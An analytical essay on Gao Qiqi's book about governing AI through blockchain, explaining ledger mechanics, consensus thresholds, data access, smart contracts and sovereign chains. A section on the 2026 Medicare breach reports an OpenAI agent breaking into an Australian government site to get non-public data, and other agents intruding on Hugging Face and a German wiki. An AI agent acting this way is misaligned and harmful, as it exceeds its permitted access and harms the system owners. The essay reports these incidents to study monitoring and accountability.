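# Gao Qiqi on AI governance and the blockchain revolution

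## The book and its central claim

Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) is a Chinese political scientist who writes on how states and international bodies should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that work connects AI to blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. A blockchain, or distributed ledger, is a record that several parties keep in matching copies, with each new entry cryptographically linked to earlier ones. Gao sets out the connection mainly in the book 《人工智能治理与区块链革命》 (*Artificial Intelligence Governance and the Blockchain Revolution*). The book treats AI as a revolution in what a society can produce and blockchain as a revolution in the relations among those who produce, and it looks to blockchain to solve problems that AI creates.

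### The author and the editions

The publisher's biography for the English edition, Gao and Zhang (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Governance and the Blockchain Revolution*, lists Gao as director of the Institute of Political Science at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, and of a second institute for AI and big-data indices. Gao has since moved to Fudan University. Its staff page *加快数字化发展与建设数字中国的政治保障研究* (2025), about a state-funded project on the politics of building a "digital China", lists Gao as a professor of international politics in the School of International Relations and Public Affairs. That project ran from 2018 to 2020. An earlier one, *全面推进依法治国与国家治理现代化研究*, dealt with the rule of law and the modernisation of state governance. Gao also planned two indices, one measuring states' participation in global governance and the other how well they govern at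 home. So Gao came to AI from the study of government, and the blockchain writings use the vocabulary of that field.

Gao has also had a formal advisory role as one of eight members of the national committee on the governance of new-generation AI, according to the publisher's biography. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, which lists the posts of another member who joined in 2019, places the committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Membership suggests that officials were willing to hear Gao's views on AI, but it does not make the book's proposals government policy.

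Springer published the English edition in March 2024, in its series Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law. The co-author, Jiteng Zhang, is a research fellow at the institute that Gao directed. The book is 186 pages long, as is a further print edition, Zhang and Gao (2025). The first three of its six chapters deal with AI. Chapter one covers the "intelligent revolution" (Gao's name for the social change that AI and related technologies drive) and its effect on world politics, chapter two covers managing risk and building an "intelligent society", and chapter three covers the future of global AI governance. Chapter four turns to blockchain and global economic governance, and chapter five to blockchain in global and urban governance. Springer advertises a discussion of smart cities, which is presumably in chapter five. The last chapter concerns "intelligent civilization" and the social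 sciences. Springer also says the book argues for "algorithmic politics" as a new field of research, which would fit in that chapter.

Springer calls the book "the first professional academic work in China" to discuss AI and blockchain together. In April 2019, a Chinese press published Qu and Lin (2019), *Blockchain+AI*, which describes how blockchain could support AI in data storage, security, trust and cooperation. SMU IIE, the university institute where Lin worked, billed that book as the first to discuss the relationship systematically. Springer's claim may rest on the word "academic", since Qu and Lin offered readers ideas for start-ups and investment, or on the date of the Chinese original. Either way, a Chinese book had already covered the combination before 2024.

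### Forces and relations of production

The book's central claim uses two Marxist terms, productive forces and relations of production. Productive forces are the tools, skills and techniques a society can produce with. The economists Yu Yuxin and Zhang Yugui define them as the human ability to use and transform nature, in an article in *理论学习参考* (2020), a reader from the Party propaganda department of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Relations of production are the arrangements among people under which they produce. Liu, in *New Production Relations Driven by New Quality Productive Forces*, lists ownership, the form of the enterprise, distribution and the structure of management. For example, a power loom is part of the productive forces, while the relations of production include the fact that a mill owner owns the loom, hires the weaver and keeps the profit.

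In the orthodox version of the theory, the productive forces change first and the relations of production have to adapt. Relations that suited the old tools hold back the new ones until people change the relations. Zhang Jianyun's article on big data and productive forces, *大数据技术体系与当代生产力革命*, quotes Marx's best-known illustration, that the hand mill yields a society of feudal lords and the steam mill a society of industrial capitalists. Yu and Zhang Yugui apply the theory to the present, describing the reform of Chinese state governance as an adjustment of relations to forces that information technology has altered.

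Gao and Zhang's pairing fits this scheme. AI, in the words of the book's abstract, is "a productivity revolution", and its growth brings challenges of privacy, security and fairness. Blockchain is "a revolution in production relations", and will supply important solutions to those challenges. The abstract thus makes two claims that can come apart. One classifies the technologies. The other is practical, that ledgers can reduce particular harms from AI, and it could be true even if the Marxist classification were wrong. (Zhang Jianyun, for one, lists blockchain among the new productive forces, next to AI.)

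Among Gao's contemporaries, Shan Zhiguang gave the clearest explanation of how software could be a relation of production. Shan, a department director at the State Information Center, a government research body, called blockchain the production relations of the information age at a Central Party School seminar in December 2019, also described in the Nanjing reader. On this account, data are the means of production. Government departments and regions guard their data as if they were private property, and putting the data on a shared ledger brings them closer to public ownership. This makes the slogan more than a metaphor, because a change in who may hold and use the means of production is what Marxists mean by a change in the relations of production. But the change would come from the decision to share the data, and the ledger is a way of carrying out that decision.

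The slogan was already in circulation. A blog post apparently from 2018 is titled *Blockchain is the production relationship of the future society*. Around 2020 Huang Yi of Peking University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence used the exact pair, calling AI the new productive force and blockchain the new production relation, according to a repost titled *Peking University Professor*. Gao's contribution seems to lie more in how he used the pair. Huang was concerned with the open sharing of data and the blog post with the reorganisation of business, whereas Gao and Zhang put the pair at the centre of a book on governing AI.

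### How a ledger works

Whether a ledger can do this job depends on what it can guarantee, and the guarantees start from a hash function. This is a procedure, H, that turns any input into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, a tiny change in the input gives a quite different one, and with a well-designed function it is impracticable to find two inputs that give the same string. The hash of entry number i is

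h_i = H(h_(i-1), data_i, time_i)

where h_(i-1) is the hash of the entry before, data_i is the content and time_i is the time of recording. Most systems bundle many entries into a block and hash the block, hence the name, but the logic is the same.

Suppose entry 41 records that one firm paid another 100 yuan, and someone later changes the figure to 10. This changes the hash of entry 41, but entry 42 still contains the old hash, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. A forger could also recompute every entry from 42 onward. The forged copy would then be consistent with itself, and only a comparison with somebody else's copy would expose it. The hashes therefore offer little protection without independent copies.

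The computers that keep these copies are called nodes, and they use a rule called a consensus mechanism to agree on which entries to add. The technology overview in the Nanjing reader classifies blockchains by who takes part. Anyone can take part in a public chain, such as Bitcoin's. A consortium chain admits only members chosen in advance, such as a group of banks that settle payments with one another, and preselected nodes control the approval of entries. One organisation holds all the permissions on a private chain. Consortium and private chains are both permissioned chains.

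The same overview says that a forger would need at least 51 per cent of all nodes. That is a loose version of the rule for Bitcoin, where what counts is a majority of computing power. Many permissioned chains have a different threshold. Among the methods that the overview names for consortium chains is PBFT, short for Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance. A "Byzantine" fault is the worst kind: the faulty node may fall silent, or lie, or tell different things to different partners. To tolerate f such nodes, a system of this type needs

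n = 3f + 1

nodes in total, and 2f + 1 of them have to approve an entry.

With ten nodes (n = 10), of which up to three are faulty (f = 3), an entry needs seven approvals. Any two groups of seven share at least 7 + 7 − 10 = 4 nodes. At most three of those four are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest node does not approve two contradictory entries for the same place in the ledger. The ten nodes therefore cannot approve both "paid 100" and "paid 10" for that place. The three faulty nodes also cannot halt the ledger by refusing to answer, because the other seven are enough to approve an entry.

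With a fourth faulty node, neither guarantee holds. Two groups of seven could overlap in exactly the four faulty nodes, which could vote one way with one group and the opposite way with the other. The four could also stay silent, leaving six nodes, one short of the number needed. The reason a node misbehaves makes no difference, so a single body that directs four of the ten is as dangerous as four separate intruders. Raft, another method on the overview's list, protects against nodes that crash but not against nodes that send false messages.

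### Many centres instead of none

Gao's own view of the technology is clearest in a short essay, *区块链与智能革命的未来* (2019) ("The Future of Blockchain and the Intelligent Revolution"), published in Study Times (学习时报), the newspaper of the Central Party School. The essay probably appeared in August, since the link to the original contains the date 23 August. A reprint by China's institute of certified public accountants gives the date as 27 September 2019, but the institute's dates do not reliably show when a text was first published. It dated its reprint of Xinhua's *把区块链作为核心技术自主创新重要突破口* (2019) 8 November, although Xinhua sent out that dispatch on 25 October.

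On either date, Gao was writing before the high point of political attention to blockchain in China, the Politburo study session of 24 October 2019. Xi Jinping used that session to call for faster development and for deep integration of blockchain with AI, big data and the internet of things. The state had already been interested for some time. Li Zhiguo (2017), in *区块链何以写入国家战略*, reported that the national informatisation plan for 2016 to 2020 listed blockchain next to AI. Gao's essay can't have been a response to Xi's speech, but it shares some of its concerns. Gao complains that Western companies and associations drive the underlying systems (the examples are Bitcoin, Ethereum and IBM's Hyperledger), while Chinese firms mostly build applications on top of them. Writing during the US-China trade dispute, Gao asks for domestic replacements, regional pilots, trials of digital currency and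 Chinese technical standards.

The essay's argument begins with bookkeeping, which means recording information about economic activity. Gao calls this a key form of power in human society. Whoever keeps the only register of land or debts can decide who owns what, and everyone else has to accept what it records. Gao writes that this power has mostly had a single centre until now. On a blockchain, every party can take part in the bookkeeping and holds a separate copy of the accounts.

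Gao argues that a blockchain still has several centres, so it should be called polycentric (多中心) rather than decentralised (去中心). Most writers would call it decentralised. The technical review *区块链技术的应用进展与发展趋势* (He, Yi and Chen, 2018) describes blockchain as a new decentralised way of computing, and a later Study Times article, *推进区块链创新发展要解决好四方面问题* (2020), puts decentralisation first among blockchain's features.

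Whether "polycentric" means something different from "decentralised" depends on the kind of chain. If every participant in a public chain counts as a centre, the two words describe the same thing and the dispute is about words. Gao's term has a distinct meaning when the centres are few and known, as in the example of ten nodes. The Nanjing reader uses "multi-centred" only for consortium chains and calls public chains fully decentralised. Gao does not distinguish between types of chain in the essay or discuss consensus mechanisms. Gao's description of open participation fits a public chain, but "polycentric" fits a permissioned one better.

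The choice of word also had a political side. Hu's *Paradoxical Infrastructuring* (2025), a study of China's enthusiasm first for blockchain and then for AI, describes developers, influencers and investors who made a show of decentralisation while profiting from a state-approved version of it. A blockchain with several centres is easier to reconcile with a strong state than one with none. Gao does not give this reason and presents the term simply as the more accurate description.

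Gao also disputes the description of blockchain as "trustless", which some of the literature uses to mean that strangers can deal with each other without relying on a middleman or on one another's reputation. Gao argues that blockchain adds trust, because more accurate and credible records let people rely on each other more. This "digital trust" is based on algorithms and takes the place of social trust between people. The two descriptions are closer than Gao allows, since under both the parties need not know each other. Still, Gao's version is a useful reminder that the parties have to trust the code and the nodes that run it.

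Gao makes these corrections to support a larger comparison between blockchain and governance. Governance, Gao writes, has been a core concept of the social sciences for some thirty years, and it stands for many centres, transparency, trust and justice. Blockchain comes close to meeting these conditions by technical means. Its several ledgers provide the many centres, and its algorithms provide trust. Its traceability provides transparency, since anyone can confirm a past transaction by comparing ledgers. Gao does not name a feature that would provide justice.

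The essay does not yet contain the book's formula. Gao writes that connecting things to one another produces new productive forces and that intelligent machines will create new social relations, but never calls blockchain a relation of production. Instead, Gao calls AI and blockchain the A side and B side of the intelligent revolution's technology, a play on their English initials. Gao describes three uses for blockchain: tracing hackers, controlling access to personal data, and letting machines settle their dealings with each other automatically. The first two address security and privacy, two of the three problems named in the book's abstract. Gao offers no specific mechanism in the essay for the third, fairness.

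## How a ledger would hold AI systems and their users to account

Gao's three uses for blockchain would respectively record network activity, who opened which data, and the agreements that machines make with each other.

### Tracing attackers

Gao's main security worry is terrorism. As intelligent machines spread, hackers could cause crashes by manipulating driverless cars, or attack medical devices and critical infrastructure. In the Study Times essay, Gao proposes recording all network activity on a blockchain. Some tracing is already possible on the internet, but Gao objects that it depends on a single centre. If several parties held the record, investigators could establish more reliably what had happened and who had done it, and severe legal punishment would then deter others. Gao also calls this an open form of supervision, which suggests that many people could read the record, but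 Gao doesn't specify who.

Gao's proposal works best in cases like the following. Suppose an attacker sends a false command to a driverless car, and the car crashes. The car's computer records the time, the command and the sender's digital signature. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Copies of the record go to the manufacturer, an insurer and the traffic authority. After the crash, the attacker breaks into the manufacturer's system and deletes the entry. The other two copies still contain it, so investigators can see from the mismatch where to look. If the manufacturer had kept the only log, the evidence would be gone.

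It works less well when the entry was false from the start. Xu Zhong and Zou Chuanwei (2018) explain why in *区块链能做什么、不能做什么？* ("What Can Blockchain Do, and What Can It Not Do?"), a working paper in a series from China's central bank. When someone transfers a bitcoin, the nodes can check against the ledger that the sender has it. They can't verify information about the outside world, such as the headline from *The Times* about a bank rescue in Bitcoin's first block. Recording such information on a chain makes it hard to alter but doesn't make it true. If an attacker fools the car's camera with a doctored road sign, the ledger will preserve the car's mistaken reading, and there will be no hostile command to trace.

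Guo Xunhua (2018) of Tsinghua University makes a similar point about used cars in *区块链的边界* ("The Boundaries of Blockchain"). A ledger can prove that a seller posted a certain description and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the description fits the car. A complete repair history would help, but only if manufacturers, dealers, owners and garages all submitted accurate entries on time, and a ledger can't make them do so. Guo thinks a central trading platform is better placed to collect and check such information.

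A signature identifies a key, not the person who used it. If an attacker stole a technician's private key, the ledger would show the technician's signature. Xu and Zou consider signed entries useful for later audits, which seems right where someone has verified who holds each key, as the operators of a permissioned chain can. But Gao also writes that blockchain can give the parties to a transaction a degree of anonymity. A chain can't both hide its users and expose the hackers among them unless someone keeps a separate register that links keys to people. Even then, punishment deters only people the courts can reach, and a hacker who works for a foreign government may have little to fear.

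Recording "all network activity" would also be difficult because there is so much of it. By Guo's figures, a full copy of Bitcoin's ledger took up more than 150 gigabytes by early 2018, and Bitcoin handled about 30 million transactions a year. The payment service Alipay handled 1.48 billion on a single day in November 2017, about as many as Bitcoin would handle in 49 years at that rate. Payments are only a small part of what people and machines do online. A permissioned chain can run much faster than Bitcoin, but if every node keeps a full copy, the storage problem remains. In practice, somebody would have to choose what to log, and attackers would look for activity that wasn't logged.

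### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 offers a test of the idea, although Gao describes attacks on AI systems and in this case an AI system was the intruder.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, to research spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. In the early hours of 19 June it hacked into another site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, and retrieved both public and non-public data. (An Associated Press report, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), gives the date as 18 July, probably a slip for June.) OpenAI's security team had documented the breach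 by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The harm was small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". The government was angry about the delay. The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*), so it apparently did not know for the first six to eight weeks. For at least the last 29 days, it knew but had not told the Australian government.

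A shared log would not by itself have made the breach known sooner. OpenAI evidently had the records, since its review found the breach in them, but nobody had looked at the right ones in time. A security researcher quoted by Coker concluded that organisations need dedicated real-time monitoring of their agents. Another OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in an intrusion that lasted days. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained it. A regulator with its own copy of the log could have searched it independently, but it would have needed permission to read the records and tools to find one intrusion among billions of runs.

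How much a regulator can read depends on the design. One standard technique, which Gao's essay does not mention, lets a company commit itself to its records without showing them. The company hashes the log of each run. It then hashes those hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. Every day it sends the new root to the regulator. If the company later produces the log of one run, the regulator can check it against the root using one extra hash for each level of the tree. With N runs there are log₂ N levels. For 2³⁰ runs, or about a billion, and hashes of 32 bytes, the proof takes up

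log₂(2³⁰) × 32 = 30 × 32 = 960 bytes

which is less than a page of text. If anyone has changed the log since the root went out, the check fails.

Australian officials could have learned nothing from such a root in June, but it would have become useful in September. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, ABC News reports. With the root, officials could have checked that the log OpenAI showed them was the log from June, though they could not have been sure it was complete. A readable copy of the log might have alerted them much earlier, but it would also have given a foreign government OpenAI's unreleased research and any personal data its agents had come across. If OpenAI had shared its log only with an American regulator, Australia would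 have depended on that regulator to pass on the news.

Outside access could have made the most difference after 12 August. If OpenAI had been obliged to enter its finding in a log that Australian officials could read, they might have known four weeks sooner. But a reporting law could impose that obligation without a blockchain, and Australia is moving toward such a law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that a review of the incident recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". A ledger could add a timestamp that the company can't backdate, so that the regulator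 can tell whether the company met the deadline.

Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式 AI治理* ("Distributed AI Governance"), is more hopeful about voluntary arrangements. Jiang proposes communities of organisations that follow common rules and use technology to guarantee trust among themselves. Reasons to join include reputation and market pressure. This is close to Gao's preference for several centres. But Jiang also considers centralised public authority indispensable where AI causes serious safety problems, and OpenAI's recent record supports that caution. According to Nolan (2026), when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

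The case also complicates Gao's theory of deterrence. "It wasn't asked to," Marles said of the agent, and there is no reason to think the prospect of prison would have stopped it. Any punishment would have to fall on the company. The Australian inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and Bot Mutiny reports that the government is considering options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Under such a law, a company's own logs could become the main evidence against it. That would make independent copies more valuable, but it would also give the company a stronger motive to log less.

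### Access to personal data

Gao's second concern is that personal information leaks more easily as intelligent machines multiply, and that criminals trade it as a kind of property. The Study Times essay proposes keeping the original data encrypted and giving users different keys according to their purpose and the content they need. Every use leaves a timestamp. A hospital, for example, might give a doctor a key to a patient's whole file and a drug researcher a key to ages and test results only. If the researcher's key opened four thousand files in one night, the hospital would see this in the log and could withdraw the key.

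The scheme gives good protection against a nosy insider. It is much weaker once the researcher has decrypted the data, because the researcher can then copy it, sell it or train an AI model on it without needing the key again. The log records that the researcher opened the files, but not what happened next. The hospital could instead keep the data on its own computers and answer researchers' questions there. That would be safer, but the safety would come from the hospital's control over the data and would not need a ledger.

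This proposal is also hard to combine with a full record of network activity, because that record would itself be an enormous store of personal data. Even if the contents remain encrypted, an entry showing that a cancer clinic opened someone's file reveals something about that person's health. Gao does not discuss this conflict. Encrypting the activity log as well, and giving investigators a key only for a particular case, would ease it, but the body that decides who gets the keys would itself become a powerful centre.

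Permanence makes mistakes harder to undo. The administrator of an ordinary database can delete a record, whereas removing an old entry from a blockchain breaks the hashes that follow it, and other parties still have their copies. Encrypted entries are at risk for as long as the copies exist, because a key may leak or the encryption may become breakable. For this reason it is better to keep personal data off the chain and record only a hash. Even a hash can give the data away if there are few possible inputs. A Chinese mobile number has eleven digits, of which the first is always 1, so there are at most 10¹⁰ numbers to try. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second would find the right one within

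10¹⁰ / 10⁹ = 10 seconds.

Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this kind of search. If the holder later destroys the data and the random number, the hash that stays on the chain reveals practically nothing.

Other researchers have looked for ways to edit the chain itself, which Yuan Yong and Wang Fei-Yue (2020) discuss in *可编辑区块链* ("Editable Blockchain"). One method uses a special hash function that comes with a secret key. Whoever has the key can replace an entry with another that produces the same hash, so the chain still appears intact. The key holder can then remove private data, but can also rewrite evidence, which Gao wants a ledger to prevent.

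Governments have some experience with simpler versions of these ideas. Zeng Yu and Jiang Peiyuan, in *区块链驱动的数字化协同治理* ("Blockchain-Driven Digital Collaborative Governance"), reviewed 111 Chinese and English works and found that blockchain can be used for digital certificates, tracing and authenticating sources, and sharing data. They also found obstacles in practical conditions, people's willingness to take part, and institutional arrangements. Because the review uses selected cases to explain how the technology works, it is better evidence that such systems are possible than that they usually succeed.

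### Contracts between machines

Smart contracts are programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met. Gao wants them because he thinks people will not have time to manage their machines. A household might have several intelligent machines, or even dozens, and they would become a burden if people had to handle every dealing that involved them. The worry is reasonable, since thirty machines form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, even without counting machines outside the household.

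The agent in charge of a home battery might agree to sell electricity to a neighbour's car charger at 0.6 yuan a unit. The ledger would hold the terms and the payments, and both households could read them. When a meter reported that ten units had arrived, the program would transfer 6 yuan, so nobody would have to send a bill.

But the program depends entirely on the meter, and a faulty one would trigger payment for electricity that never arrived. Xu and Zou discuss two ways of bringing outside facts onto a chain. One is to rely on a single trusted source, which brings back the centre that blockchain was supposed to remove. The other is to let many people vote on what happened and reward those who vote close to the average, which fails if the voters share a bias. Xu and Zou also point out that a smart contract can't collect a debt from an empty account. If the neighbour paid at the end of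 the month, the program could guarantee payment only by locking up the neighbour's money in advance.

Gao defines these deals as ones that machines reach by themselves, through an algorithm, in accordance with some of the principles of human society. Gao warns that a contract that violates basic human values is certain to be dangerous, and concludes that the design must conform to those values and to common rules of conduct. In the essay, Gao does not explain who would choose the values or how a programmer would write them down.

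Suppose the power fails while someone in the house depends on an electric oxygen machine. A decent person would immediately stop selling electricity to the neighbour's car, but the program will go on selling unless its author thought of this case. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not provide for every eventuality. Xu and Zou argue that all contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything. People handle unforeseen cases by making exceptions and, if necessary, going to court, whereas a smart contract either executes or fails.

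The nodes would not catch the problem either. Xu and Zou distinguish machine consensus, which nodes reach by following an algorithm, from governance consensus, which people reach by settling their conflicting interests and opinions. Machine consensus can confirm that the battery's program ran as written, but only people can decide that it should have stopped. Gao's condition therefore requires governance consensus, and the essay gives no procedure for reaching it.

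The members of a household could set and approve general rules, such as a spending limit, a battery reserve for medical equipment, and a way to halt any contract, then leave the individual deals to the machines. This seems the most workable reading of Gao's proposal, but it gives up some of the automatic execution that makes smart contracts attractive. Changing the rules can also be slow if they are built into the chain. Guo notes that even a simple setting in Bitcoin, such as the maximum block size, can change only if more than half of the participating computers adopt the new value.

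Agents built on language models can interpret a vague instruction such as "keep everyone in the house safe", which could help in cases no programmer foresaw. But the household then relies on the agent's judgement, rather than the contract, as its safeguard. The Medicare breach is also a warning about relying on that judgement, because OpenAI's agent had an ordinary research task and broke in when it could not get the data by permitted means.

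### Fairness

Neither the essay nor the abstract of Gao and Zhang's book names a mechanism for fairness, and none of the book's chapter titles include the word "fairness".

One possible mechanism is to extend traceability to AI decisions. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans could log every application, the decision and the version of the model that made it. If the bank approved 60 per cent of applicants from one district and 40 per cent from another, an auditor would see the gap, and the bank could not quietly delete the refusals. People might still disagree about whether the gap is unfair. Some would demand equal approval rates, while others would demand equal treatment for applicants who are equally likely to repay, and the bank may be unable to satisfy both when repayment rates differ between the districts. To detect discrimination by sex or ethnicity, the auditor would also need to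 know each applicant's sex or ethnicity, which is the kind of information that Gao's access keys are supposed to protect.

Fairness might also mean a fair share of the wealth that AI produces, which would suit the book's interest in relations of production. A smart contract could pay people whenever a company used their data to train a model. But it would pay only the share written into it, so they would still have to bargain over that share.

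## Who would control the ledger

Gao's case for blockchain starts from the power of whoever keeps the books, but it falls short of a plan to restrain the companies and governments that control AI. In the Study Times essay, he doesn't say who a blockchain's several centres should be, or that they should restrain whoever kept the books before.

Gao never complains in the essay that technology companies are too powerful at home, and even wants them to try out digital currencies. Nor is concentrated power among the three problems that Gao and Zhang list in the book's abstract. The one concentration of power that Gao clearly objects to in the essay is the Western hold on blockchain's underlying systems. (In *从独占幻想到全球共享* (2024), Gao makes a similar complaint about American control of AI.)

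### Advice to China

Gao's first recommendation, to replace Western base technology with Chinese technology, follows from this complaint. The worry is fair, but Gao's examples are unlike a component that a foreign supplier can stop shipping. Bitcoin, Ethereum and Hyperledger are open source, so a Chinese firm could keep running and changing its own copy, though it would lose influence over the version that everyone else uses.

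Patent data from two years later support Gao's view that China was stronger in applications than in foundations. *区块链技术专利及其布局分析* (2021), a study of blockchain patents by Wang Jingxian, Yan Yafei and He Xiao, draws on the Derwent Innovation database. China was the largest source of patents and the largest market for them, but the highly cited patents were mostly American. Leading Chinese institutions filed mainly at home, while leading American ones filed around the world. Citations are only a rough measure of importance, and much blockchain software is never patented.

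Gao's second recommendation is to experiment region by region, with local governments running trials of a national digital currency and companies trying out their own. He points out that many of China's reforms since the late 1970s began as local pilots. He also takes Facebook's plan for a currency called Libra as a sign that the United States was proceeding by pilots, although Libra was a company's project, not a government trial. Local pilots are a sensible, inexpensive way to find technical faults, but they are a poor test of whether a ledger spreads power, because the participants in one city usually answer to the same government.

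The pilots would in turn produce Chinese standards, both technical and "social". Gao values standards because whoever sets them gains an institutional voice and shapes later competition. If a Chinese standard fixed how a trade ledger identifies a cargo's owner, a foreign port that wanted to connect would have to identify owners the same way, even if its government had never agreed to the rule.

China has since moved in the direction Gao recommended, though that doesn't show that officials were following Gao. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2023), a government research institute, reported in its annual white paper that the country's system of standards was becoming more complete and that its blockchain infrastructure was beginning to show results. It described "open" consortium chains, which can support many nodes and very large numbers of transactions, as an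 important direction for innovation. According to Asia Times (2026), China prefers to build from invoices, cargo records and payment obligations, and Hong Kong could link its consortium chains to public blockchains abroad. One remaining limit is that the surrounding ecosystem is underdeveloped.

Some Americans now have the same worry about China that Gao had about the West. *China’s Blockchain Playbook*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's warning that dominance of blockchain infrastructure could give the Chinese Communist Party "unprecedented influence globally". In *区块链技术融入全球经济治理* (2020) ("Integrating Blockchain into Global Economic Governance"), the economists Chen Weiguang and Yuan Jing argue more generally that if most of the organisations on a chain and most of its regulators come from one or a few countries, those countries may in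 practice make the rules. They conclude that China should help to write the standards, but their argument would apply equally to a chain that China dominated.

### A world currency with real names

The most ambitious ledger associated with Gao is a digital world currency, the E-SDR. Zhang Jiteng, co-author of the book, described it in a 2019 paper whose first note credits Gao with the planning, design and core ideas. The name comes from the International Monetary Fund's Special Drawing Rights, a reserve asset the Fund allocates to member states.

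The E-SDR would have three layers: the currency itself, a set of real-name accounts, and a set of identity codes. The codes may be biometric, meaning based on a bodily feature such as a fingerprint. Zhang also suggests that tax and social security could be built in.

Suppose someone pays a shop 100 units, including 5 units of tax. The program could send 95 units to the shop and 5 to the treasury in the same step. It could pay a pension just as directly, and both tax evasion and benefit fraud would become harder. But the same system can also block payments automatically. Anyone with access to all three layers could link a purchase to a person's name and biometric data. Gao promised the parties to a transaction some anonymity in the essay, but real-name accounts largely remove it. Biometric codes would also make a leak worse, because people can't change their fingerprints the way they can change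 a password.

The currency would rely on a price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods, and someone would have to choose the basket. Suppose food prices rise by 10 per cent and machinery prices stay the same. If food makes up half of the basket, the index rises by 5 per cent, but if food makes up a fifth, it rises by 2 per cent. An issuer that responded to a rising index by creating less money would cut money creation more sharply in the first case. Countries that import food might therefore want a different basket from those that import machinery. A shared ledger would let every node check that the issuer had applied the agreed formula, but the countries would still have to agree on the formula and on who appoints the issuer.

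Such a currency might well reduce the power of one state over others. Chen and Yuan describe the two main systems for international payments, SWIFT and CHIPS, as tools the United States uses to extend its jurisdiction abroad, and they expect blockchain settlement to weaken that hold. The same currency could also increase governments' power over the people who use it. We therefore can't infer much about what any state can do to an account holder from how many states share control of the ledger.

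### Ten nodes and their owners

In the ten-node chain from the first section, where an entry needs seven approvals, shared bookkeeping can coexist with central control. The number of independent parties behind the nodes matters because a party with four nodes can block any entry, and a party with seven can approve entries alone.

| Nodes held by each party | Fewest parties that can block an entry | Fewest parties that can approve an entry |
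|---|---:|---:|
| Ten parties with 1 each | 4 | 7 |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row has ten nodes and ten copies of the ledger. If the chain recorded AI incidents, a developer with four nodes could keep an embarrassing report off it. A ministry with seven could do the same, and could also approve a false report over everyone else's objections. It would not need to own the seven nodes if it could give orders to the organisations that ran them.

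Control can come from the software as well as from votes. Chen and Yuan add that a chain's developers, code reviewers and testers also need to be numerous and independent, since a small group that maintains the software could interfere with the data. Yang Hao (2021), in *链基治理* ("Chain-Based Governance"), advises states on how to use this kind of influence. Yang argues that the key for a state is to master the consensus mechanism, which it can do by governing a blockchain from outside. For instance, a government might license the node operators or require a particular version of the software, and the chain's own records could still look regular.

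In China, a blockchain that openly accepts state authority is called a sovereign blockchain. The city of Guiyang introduced the term in a 2016 white paper, though the Study Times essay doesn't use it. Chen and Yuan summarise the idea as "code plus law". A sovereign blockchain adds state sovereignty, government supervision and technical intervention, which they admit makes it less than fully decentralised. They defend this as a way to protect a state's authority over its data, particularly where public security is at stake.

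Guiyang's second white paper planned a sovereign consortium chain for city government, finance, public services and industry, to be built between 2021 and 2025, according to Huanqiu's report on the launch (2020). Huanqiu also reported that, in the questions and answers at the launch, the city's executive vice-mayor, Xu Hao, spoke of national management nodes, provincial and municipal root nodes, and local application nodes. This design has many centres, arranged like the levels of a government. If the upper levels could admit or remove the lower ones, adding more local nodes would not limit the upper levels.

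A sovereign blockchain could still limit the power of companies. In *The Transmutation of Sovereignty*, the legal scholar Weidong Ji explains the concept as a response to the relative decline of state sovereignty, which large online platforms have partly caused. Alibaba's Sesame Credit scores, for example, affected whether people could rent a car or book a hotel room. Beijing tightened its control over the platforms from 2020. But Ji also writes that in 2015 the Supreme People's Court system agreed to link Sesame Credit's data on people's assets, spending and whereabouts to the enforcement of judgments. A ledger that both a platform and a government could read might make such cooperation easier.

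### The case for several centres

Gao could reply that the ledger should be compared with a single log under one owner. Even the most lopsided ledger in the table improves on that. If the nodes sign their approvals and the party with seven nodes later rewrites an old entry, the three small parties can't stop it, but the signatures on their copies prove that the large party once approved something different. So a ledger can make it harder to lie about what was approved, even if one party still makes all the decisions. This helps only if the small parties are free to publish their copies.

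Several centres may also be more practical than one or none. Chen and Yuan note that more decentralised consensus mechanisms tend to be slower, which is a reason to prefer a limited number of known nodes. They propose a "polycentric" platform for blockchain governance, in which intergovernmental organisations manage, non-profit bodies help to write the standards, national regulators commission work, and developers supply it. One reason Jiang favours local communities is that regulators understand particular uses of AI less well than the organisations involved in them. Zeng and Jiang Peiyuan found that blockchain could help different bodies cooperate on public decisions, administrative services and regulation.

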